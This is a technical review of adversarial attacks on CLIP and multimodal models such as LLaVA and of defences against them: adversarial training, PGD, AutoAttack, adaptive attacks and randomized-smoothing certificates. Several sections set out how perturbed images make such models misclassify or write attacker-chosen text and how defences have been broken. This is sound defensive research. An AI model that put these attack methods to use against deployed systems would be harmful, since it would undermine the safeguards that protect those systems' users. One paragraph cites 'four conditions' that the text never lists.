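# Certified robustness and adversarial training for multimodal models under adaptive attack

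## Measured robustness and proven robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Image models are known to be bad at this. Changing a photograph's colour values by one or two per cent, in directions computed from the model's gradients, will often make a classifier misidentify an object it had recognised, even though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Multimodal language models, which take an image together with text and write text in reply, have the same weakness. A perturbed image can make such a model write a wrong caption, a wrong answer, or a sentence that the attacker chose in advance.

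Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on perturbed images. Researchers then attack the finished model and count the images it still gets right. Randomized smoothing replaces the model's output with its majority vote, or its average, over many randomly noised copies of the input, and a theorem gives a perturbation size below which the smoothed result cannot change. Adversarial training therefore usually comes with a measurement, and randomized smoothing with a proof. Both results are reported as percentages of test images, but the measurement tends to overestimate robustness while the proof tends to underestimate it, and the two often refer to different sets of perturbations.

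### From pixels to words

Much of this work builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, in batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs. The encoders learned to match each image with its caption by increasing the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of true pairs and decreasing it for all other combinations in the batch.

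To classify an image, CLIP needs no training examples of the classes. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The predicted class is the one whose sentence lies closest to the image. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) writes the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} \frac{f_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))}{\|f_{\text{img}}(x)\|\,\|f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\|}$$

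where x is the image and p(y_i) the sentence for class i. The best model of Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, correctly in this way. An attacker who can change only the image faces a simple geometric task, since the text vectors stay put: move the image vector until some other sentence is nearer.

A multimodal language model puts such an encoder in front of a language model. LLaVA is the standard test case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from CLIP's vision encoder g, a projection matrix W and the language model Vicuna. The encoder turns the image X_v into a grid of vectors, and the projection maps each of them into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors:

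$$H_v = W \cdot g(X_v)$$

The language model then reads the projected vectors as if they were words, along with the user's question, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, which takes images of 336×336 pixels and replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the dimensions as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which the projection expands to 5,120 numbers each.

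LLaVA's training kept the vision encoder frozen throughout and updated only the projection and the language model. The encoder inside the original LLaVA is therefore plain CLIP, with whatever weaknesses CLIP has. An attacker who corrupts the encoder's output corrupts everything the language model receives about the image. For the same reason, a defender can swap in a hardened encoder and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

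*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows how much easier it can be to attack the encoder than the whole model. The paper's attack leaves out the language model and pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. On Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, this took about 100 seconds on one H100 processor. An attack through the full model could run for more than 20 minutes without producing a successful adversarial example. Although this result covers only one small model, it is a warning that when an attack on the whole pipeline fails in an evaluation, it may only mean that the optimization was hard.

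### The attack as an optimization problem

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or only a similar model to practise on. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveyed 65 works with full experimental details and found 36 with black-box attackers and 16 with white-box ones. The white-box setting is the natural choice for testing a defence, because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once they leak.

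The permitted change has a perturbation budget, ε, measured in some norm. Two norms matter here. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, the square root of the summed squares. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attack is then a constrained maximization:

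$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here f is the model, δ the perturbation, y the correct answer, and L a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a classifier, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. For LLaVA, the loss is based on the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the reference answer, while a targeted attack raises the probability of a text the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are harder, so a low success rate for them is weak evidence of robustness against untargeted ones.

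Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basic method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard for both attack and training. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the step has left the permitted region, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. For the ℓ∞ norm one step is

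$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\right)$$

with step size α and Π for the move back into the budget. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times, often from several random starting points.

If PGD's step size α is badly chosen, the loss stalls early and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed APGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

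AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of APGD. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, which still has a usable gradient when a model is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. Combining attacks helps because one can miss weaknesses that another finds. For example, one model trained on CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes) kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the other loss.

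AutoAttack assumes a fixed list of classes, so it suits CLIP's classification but not a model that writes captions. To test a captioning model, the evaluator has to attack a sequence of tokens, each depending on the ones before, and plain PGD can do this badly. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), PGD failed to steer LLaVA's output precisely on random pairs of prompts and images, so the paper used a stronger attack that optimizes over a transformed variable instead of the pixels. Current tests of LLaVA, such as those in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), run APGD for 100 steps at 4/255 and 8/255 and add a stronger staged attack, APGD-Ensemble, at 8/255.

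### What adversarial training promises

Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximization inside the training objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the developer looks for model weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted perturbation of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed copies.

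If the formula's inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody computes the inner maximum. PGD finds a high point of the loss, and a higher one may exist, so a low loss under PGD does not guarantee robustness. The claim of robustness therefore depends on a conjecture, which Mądry and colleagues stated openly, that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find perturbations much worse than the ones PGD finds.

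Their evidence was decent. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many distinct local maxima, but the losses at those maxima clustered tightly, without outliers. Later tests have also mostly supported the conjecture, at least for this model. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Three points is a real loss, though several rival defences in the same test lost more than thirty. However, the model learns to withstand only the kind of perturbation it trained on, and the clustering was observed only in gradient searches, which could all miss the same isolated peak.

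### Two bounds on one number

A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of test images it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers want to know this number, but no one can compute it directly for large networks.

Robust accuracy, the share of images a model still answers correctly after a particular attack, is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Every adversarial example is a concrete image that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the failure, so a safe image is never counted as broken. However, an attack can easily miss failures, and a better attack can only lower robust accuracy.

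A certificate works from below. For each image it yields a certified radius, a size of perturbation below which the result provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of images that the model answers correctly and with a radius of at least ε. Those images are safe. The others may be safe too, if the proof technique was too crude to show it. Hence

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}$$

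for the same model, the same test images, the same norm and the same budget.

Both bounds exist for one of the models Croce and Hein tested, a classifier for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its developers had proved a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32% and reported 96.38% against their own attacks. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, a range this narrow being possible only for small models, and the original measurement was more than two points too high.

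The first of the four conditions is the easiest to overlook. A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed model, which votes over noisy copies of an image, and does not protect the original model when it runs on a single clean image. The proof also holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, because the developer has to estimate the vote by sampling. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) reports that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image.

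The inequality also limits which comparisons between two defences are valid. If model A has 40% robust accuracy and model B has 30% certified accuracy, at the same norm and budget, these figures do not show which is more robust. A's worst-case accuracy could be anything from 0 to 40%, and B's anything from 30% up to its accuracy on clean images. The figures would show that B is more robust only if its certified accuracy were higher than A's robust accuracy. Two robust accuracies are comparable only to the extent that the attacks came equally close to the worst case on both models, which is hard to know.

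### Adaptive attacks

Measured robustness therefore depends on how hard the evaluator tried to break the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. The paper also points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender must show that no attack succeeds.

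Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on what is now usually called gradient masking, in which the model still has adversarial examples but following its gradients no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Some of these defences had a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. The attackers ran the model unchanged on the forward pass and used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a model with thermometer encoding and adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only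 that attack. Other defences ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Random components mask gradients in another way, and this case matters most for defences that add noise. If the model draws fresh randomness at every run, the gradient from one run may point nowhere useful for the next. The answer is a noise-averaged attack (the literature calls it expectation over transformation, or EOT), which follows the average gradient over n draws r₁, …, rₙ of the randomness:

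$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers called a strong attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible", and their own best attack left 32.8% accuracy. Another attack, which averaged over the random choices, reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model erred in all ten runs.

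By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques, even though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The earlier evaluators had mostly reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without reconsidering what the attack should target.

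Defences often looked robust because the attacks used to test them optimised an unsuitable loss. One defence classified images by their distance to a set of fixed class centres, and kept 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with the usual cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the distances directly and cut accuracy to under 0.5%. Another defence added noise to each image and rejected those whose class scores shifted suspiciously. Its developers had tried a noise-averaged attack, with little success, and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. But PGD makes a model abnormally confident in the wrong class, and the detector picked up that abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the class scores of an ordinary image from another class, averaging that objective over the noise, and detection fell to zero.

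Choosing the wrong attack objective is especially easy when the model generates text. An attack can make one reference caption improbable, but the model may still be able to give the same description in other words.

Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, which appeared a month later and needs no tuning, is in some tension with that claim. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models without random components and got lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. With gradients averaged over 20 draws, it also lowered every reported accuracy figure for randomized defences. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test. A defence that fails it is weaker than its developers reported, but one that passes still needs to be tested with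 an attack designed for it.

There is also no reliable checklist for detecting masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs, such as black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, or accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation budget. Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject noise into the network and concluded that the list is not a conclusive test.

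### Converting between norms

Adversarial training for these models mostly uses ℓ∞ budgets, while the standard smoothing theorem gives an ℓ2 radius. For an image with d colour values, the two norms of any perturbation satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

and the right-hand side becomes an equality when every value moves by the same amount. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can therefore make an ℓ2 change of up to 388 × 4/255, or 6.1.

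| Image size | Colour values | ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 change it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 16/255 | 24.3 |
| 336×336 | 338,688 | 4/255 | 9.1 |

Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius shrinks it sharply. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at 224×224 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If an attacker changes individual values by one step each, the certificate covers changes to only about 16,000 of the image's 150,528 values. Even an ℓ2 radius of 3, the budget at which Croce and Hein tested an ImageNet model, covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255.

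The ℓ2 certificate is still useful because it covers changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 forbids, such as moving one colour value by almost half its range. The two sets of perturbations overlap, but neither contains the other, so certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is not a lower bound on accuracy under an attack at 4/255. To provide that bound, the certificate would need a radius about twelve times as large at 224×224 pixels, and about eighteen times as large at the 336×336 pixels that LLaVA-1.5 takes in.

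## Smoothing an image classifier and CLIP

To state the smoothing certificate exactly, write f for the original classifier, usually known as the base classifier, and η for noise that adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The smoothed classifier g, which returns the majority vote of f over noisy copies, is then

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

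Earlier certificates for this construction gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the votes alone can support. If f assigns x to class A on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than one half, then g still returns A after any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

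Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius is large when the noise is strong and f still gives the same answer nearly every time.

### Why a small shift cannot move the vote far

When an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the noisy copies scatter around x+δ instead of x. The two clouds of copies have the same shape, and they mostly overlap if δ is short compared with σ. Votes for A can change only as much as the clouds differ, and the proof gives the largest change any f could produce.

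In every direction at right angles to δ the two clouds are identical, so only a copy's position along δ counts. An f built to lose as many votes as possible would answer A where copies of x are common and copies of x+δ are rare. That region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For A to get a share p of the votes at x, the boundary has to lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A falls to

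$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so σΦ⁻¹(p) is the certified radius. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the vote from 90% to no lower than 75%.

With more than two classes, a slightly better version uses the runner-up's share as well:

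$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Most papers assume that all the remaining votes go to one other class, so p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the first formula again.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) gives a shorter proof. If a function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, applying the inverse normal CDF, Φ⁻¹, to the average gives a result that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic the original function is. The proof applies to averaged scores as well as votes.

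Neither proof depends on what f is, so f can be a network of any size or design. This is why smoothing reached ImageNet when other certification methods could not. This generality also means that the bound can't be improved without further information. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly the same votes at x whose smoothed version changes its answer.

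### From votes to a radius

The developer can only estimate p by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps.

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through f and note the most frequent class.
2. Run n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, with an error probability α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

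The second step uses fresh copies because the class that came first in a small sample probably got slightly more votes there than its true share, so counting the same votes again would overstate p. The procedure returns too large a radius for an image with probability at most α.

Small samples make the certified radius much smaller. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.775, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if p were known to be 0.9.

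Even unanimous votes support only a limited radius. If the true share were p, the chance of n agreeing votes would be pⁿ, so the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ change covered at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 | 0.49/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 0.81/255 |
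| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 1.05/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 1.25/255 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before, and a million copies would only bring it to 2.17. In general, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. Processing that many copies of an ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card of the time.

Getting the smoothed classifier's prediction without a certified radius takes far fewer noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction in 0.15 seconds and 65% accuracy on ImageNet. The classifier abstained when the vote was too close to call, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

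The certificate applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system only estimates that vote by sampling. For the earlier image with p = 0.9 and a certified radius of 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.6 is inside the radius but can reduce the exact vote to 53%. A system that samples 100 copies and applies the abstention test would then almost always abstain. One that took the majority of 100 copies would be wrong more than one time in five, even though the certificate is valid. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions in this way, and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote keeps a margin.

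### The ℓ∞ budget of adversarial training

An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 at 224×224 pixels allows ℓ2 changes of up to 6.1, which is more than twelve standard deviations of the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5. To certify that radius, the developer would have to establish that fewer than about 2 in 10³⁴ noisy copies get a different answer. This requires testing around 3 × 10³⁴ copies and getting the same answer for all of them. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, this would take about 10²⁴ years for one image.

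The other way to get a larger radius is to add stronger noise. With 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 1.6, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If 84% of the copies agreed, σ would have to be 6.1. The strongest noise that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet is σ = 1.0, at which the smoothed classifier got 44% of clean images right and had a certified accuracy of 12% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

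Higher resolution can increase the certified ℓ2 radius, but not the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that a large image remains recognisable under noise that would make a small one unrecognisable, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise. They proved that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the certified ℓ2 radius. But converting this to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by √d, which also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius does not change.

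They suspected that a different noise distribution might suit other norms. In 2020 Greg Yang and colleagues examined the choice of distribution for different kinds of perturbation, with discouraging results for ℓ∞. As Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) summarize it in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, certificates outside the ℓ2 norm scale with 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, and are too small to be useful. The Gaussian case shows where this factor comes from. Noise of about 4/255 is enough to hide a change of 4/255 to one colour value. But if an attacker changes all 150,528 values by that much, a classifier can combine the evidence from all of them, which makes the change √d, or 388, times easier to detect. Hiding it then requires 388 times as much noise on each value, which also hides the picture.

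Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ budget works for small images and very small budgets. Salman and colleagues converted an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. This beat the best earlier figure, 63.8%, and methods designed for ℓ∞ without smoothing. On ImageNet they certified 38.2% of images at 1/255, a quarter of the budget that adversarial training for CLIP and LLaVA commonly uses.

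### Certifying CLIP

CLIP's zero-shot classifier can serve as f unchanged. Nirala and colleagues applied the standard procedure to several versions of CLIP and to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy dropped considerably as the noise increased. CLIP was trained on clean images, and the theorem gives a useful radius only if the base classifier still classifies the image correctly under noise.

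Off-the-shelf classifiers in general have this problem. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and noise-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training. Retraining a ResNet on noisy images is routine, but retraining CLIP on hundreds of millions of noisy captioned images would be expensive.

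Unlike a fixed classifier, CLIP becomes a new classifier with each new set of class sentences, so it needs a new certificate each time. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Nirala and colleagues 67 seconds on CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

They first tried to reuse certificates between similar prompts, adapting incremental smoothing. However, even prompts whose text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.98 often gave very different values of p for the same image. The method therefore compares votes, running 10,000 noisy copies with the new prompt and looking for a stored prompt that gave the same answers on at least 99% of them. It then returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ), where p is the stored value and ζ is an upper confidence bound on the disagreement. If no stored prompt is close enough, it computes the certificate from scratch. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of ImageNet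 images had a close enough match, and the average speed-up on the ResNet-50 version was 1.32 times. At σ = 1, the method was slightly slower than starting from scratch.

Nirala and colleagues got much better results with a simpler method, which stores the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes for the 100,000 noisy copies of each image. These vectors don't depend on the prompt, so certifying a new prompt requires only their dot products with its text vectors. The certificates are identical to those of the standard procedure, and each takes 1.44 seconds instead of 67. The speedup is greater for larger encoders, up to about 1,000 times, but the stored vectors take up 205 megabytes per image and noise level.

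The error probability of 0.001 holds for a prompt that the user chose without looking at the stored votes. If the user tries a thousand prompts on the same vectors and keeps the one with the largest radius, that error probability is no longer guaranteed for the chosen prompt.

To save storage, the same paper also fits a multivariate normal distribution to the stored vectors and samples from that. This is even faster, at 137 times the standard speed, but the results are no longer certificates because CLIP's vectors may not follow a normal distribution. The estimated radius sometimes exceeded the certified one. Lowering p by 1% removed the excess in the paper's tests, but this doesn't prove that it always will.

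Lin and colleagues take approximation further by linearizing the network around the clean image, deriving a distribution over the class probabilities, and sampling from that distribution instead of running noisy images through the network. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without noise training, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The confidence bound covers the sampling error within the approximating distribution. Whether the radius holds for the real smoothed classifier depends on the linear approximation, which the derivation justifies for small noise vectors. Smoothing noise is not small, with a typical ℓ2 length of 97 for a 224×224 image at σ = 0.25. The formula of Cohen and colleagues already gives the largest possible radius for given votes, so a larger radius for the same classifier and σ can come only from avoiding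 the sampling limit or from approximation error.

The radii for CLIP also need converting before they can be compared with others. CLIP rescales an image's colour values before encoding it, and Nirala and colleagues added noise after this step, so their radii refer to the rescaled values. Cohen and colleagues added noise before rescaling, and they divided ImageNet's colour values by about 0.225. With that divisor, a radius of 1.0 after rescaling would be about 0.225 in the original image. CIFAR-10 radii are inflated further because CLIP enlarges the 32×32 images to 224×224. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, so any change to it becomes about seven times larger in ℓ2 norm. When Nirala and colleagues certified CLIP in the original image space, they found the certified robustness "very limited".

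### Making CLIP tolerate noise

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried less demanding ways to make a pretrained model accurate under noise. PromptSmooth (Hussein et al., 2024), designed for medical versions of CLIP, tunes the text prompt without changing the model's weights. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) reports that PromptSmooth performed poorly at high noise levels. This is plausible because tuning the prompt changes only the text vectors, while the errors caused by noise arise in the image encoder.

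Their follow-up, PromptSmooth++, also adapts the image side and reports significantly higher certified accuracy than existing methods across several medical models and datasets. One variant learns visual and text prompts together from a few labelled examples. The other needs no labels and, for each incoming image, trains small add-on matrices in the vision encoder to make the model more confident on noisy versions of that image.

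The second variant needs a more careful certificate than the first. The theorem compares the votes of one base classifier at x and at x+δ. If the system tunes itself on the image it receives, an attacked image produces a different classifier, and a radius computed with the weights for x is not guaranteed to hold for it. Tuning separately on each noisy copy would solve this, because the tuning would then be part of f, but it would require 100,000 rounds of tuning per certificate.

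A denoiser, a second network trained to remove noise, avoids this difficulty by cleaning each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. The two networks together form another base classifier, so the theorem still applies, and the original classifier can stay frozen. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, credit a 2020 paper by Salman and others with showing that this gives an ordinary pretrained classifier strong certified robustness. Later work used diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. The approach is attractive for CLIP because the user keeps the original model and its open vocabulary, although the denoiser has to run on every noisy copy. Nirala and colleagues suggest image preprocessing of this general kind as an alternative to retraining.

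### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

The clearest comparisons in a single norm use a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, both much smaller than LLaVA or the larger versions of CLIP. Cohen and colleagues trained both on noisy images. Salman and colleagues used the same architectures and certification procedure, but trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. The percentages are certified accuracies from 2019, before diffusion models were used for denoising.

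| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | Noise and adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 9% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Each figure comes from the best model for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. Anyone deploying a classifier has to choose σ in advance. In Cohen et al.'s experiments, the ImageNet model that was best at radius 0.5 classified 67% of clean images correctly, compared with 44% for the model that was best at radius 3.

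The gains in the last column depended on attacking the right quantity. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the base network gives to the correct class y. Salman and colleagues attacked the average of this probability over the noise, maximizing

$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[F(x'+\eta)_y\right]$$

whereas an earlier noise-averaged attack, which Cohen and colleagues had tried with little success, took the average outside the logarithm:

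$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[-\log F(x'+\eta)_y\right]$$

A small example shows why the second version fails. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on nine of ten noisy copies and one in a billion on the tenth. The average loss is then 2.17, although the correct class wins the vote nine to one. If the classifier instead gives the correct class 0.4 on all ten copies, the average loss is only 0.92, yet the correct class may well lose every vote. An attacker who maximizes the average loss can therefore use the whole budget to make a few copies extremely wrong without changing the outcome of the vote.

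The new attack's strength also depends on how many noise draws it averages over. Against the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, it did worse with one draw per step than plain PGD on the base classifier. It improved steadily up to 128 draws, where the gains stopped, bringing accuracy under attack closer to certified accuracy. An evaluator who uses too few draws will overestimate a smoothed model's robustness.

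Salman and colleagues trained with only one to eight noise samples. At each step they found an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier, added noise to it, and updated the base classifier on the noisy copies. Smoothing a base classifier after ordinary adversarial training gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to resist small perturbations of clean images but not to recognise images under noise with a norm many times larger.

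On CIFAR-10, the new models' certified accuracy was higher than the older models' accuracy under attack. Barring the small statistical error, no future attack can overturn this result, which is rare for a comparison between two defences.

The available evidence doesn't show whether smoothing gives more robustness than plain adversarial training. Nirala and colleagues note that smoothing's certified radii are typically smaller than the perturbations that adversarially trained classifiers withstand in tests, but certification gives a lower bound on robustness and attack tests give an upper bound, so the two can't be compared directly. A useful test would run the same strong attack on both models at the same ℓ2 budget, with enough noise draws for the smoothed model, and report its certified accuracy next to the attack results.

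### The trouble with averaging the radii

Many later papers on smoothing summarize a model by its average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting zero for every image the model gets wrong. Sun and colleagues make a strong case that researchers should stop using it.

A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is useless, but with enough samples its average certified radius can be arbitrarily large. All its votes agree, so only the number of samples limits its radius on the images it happens to get right. Sun and colleagues compare it with a far better classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every image, using σ = 1 and a test set with two equally common classes. The constant classifier has the larger average radius with 50 samples per image (0.565 to 0.544), the better classifier has the larger one with 100 (0.756 to 0.750),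 and the constant classifier is ahead again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909) and with any larger number.

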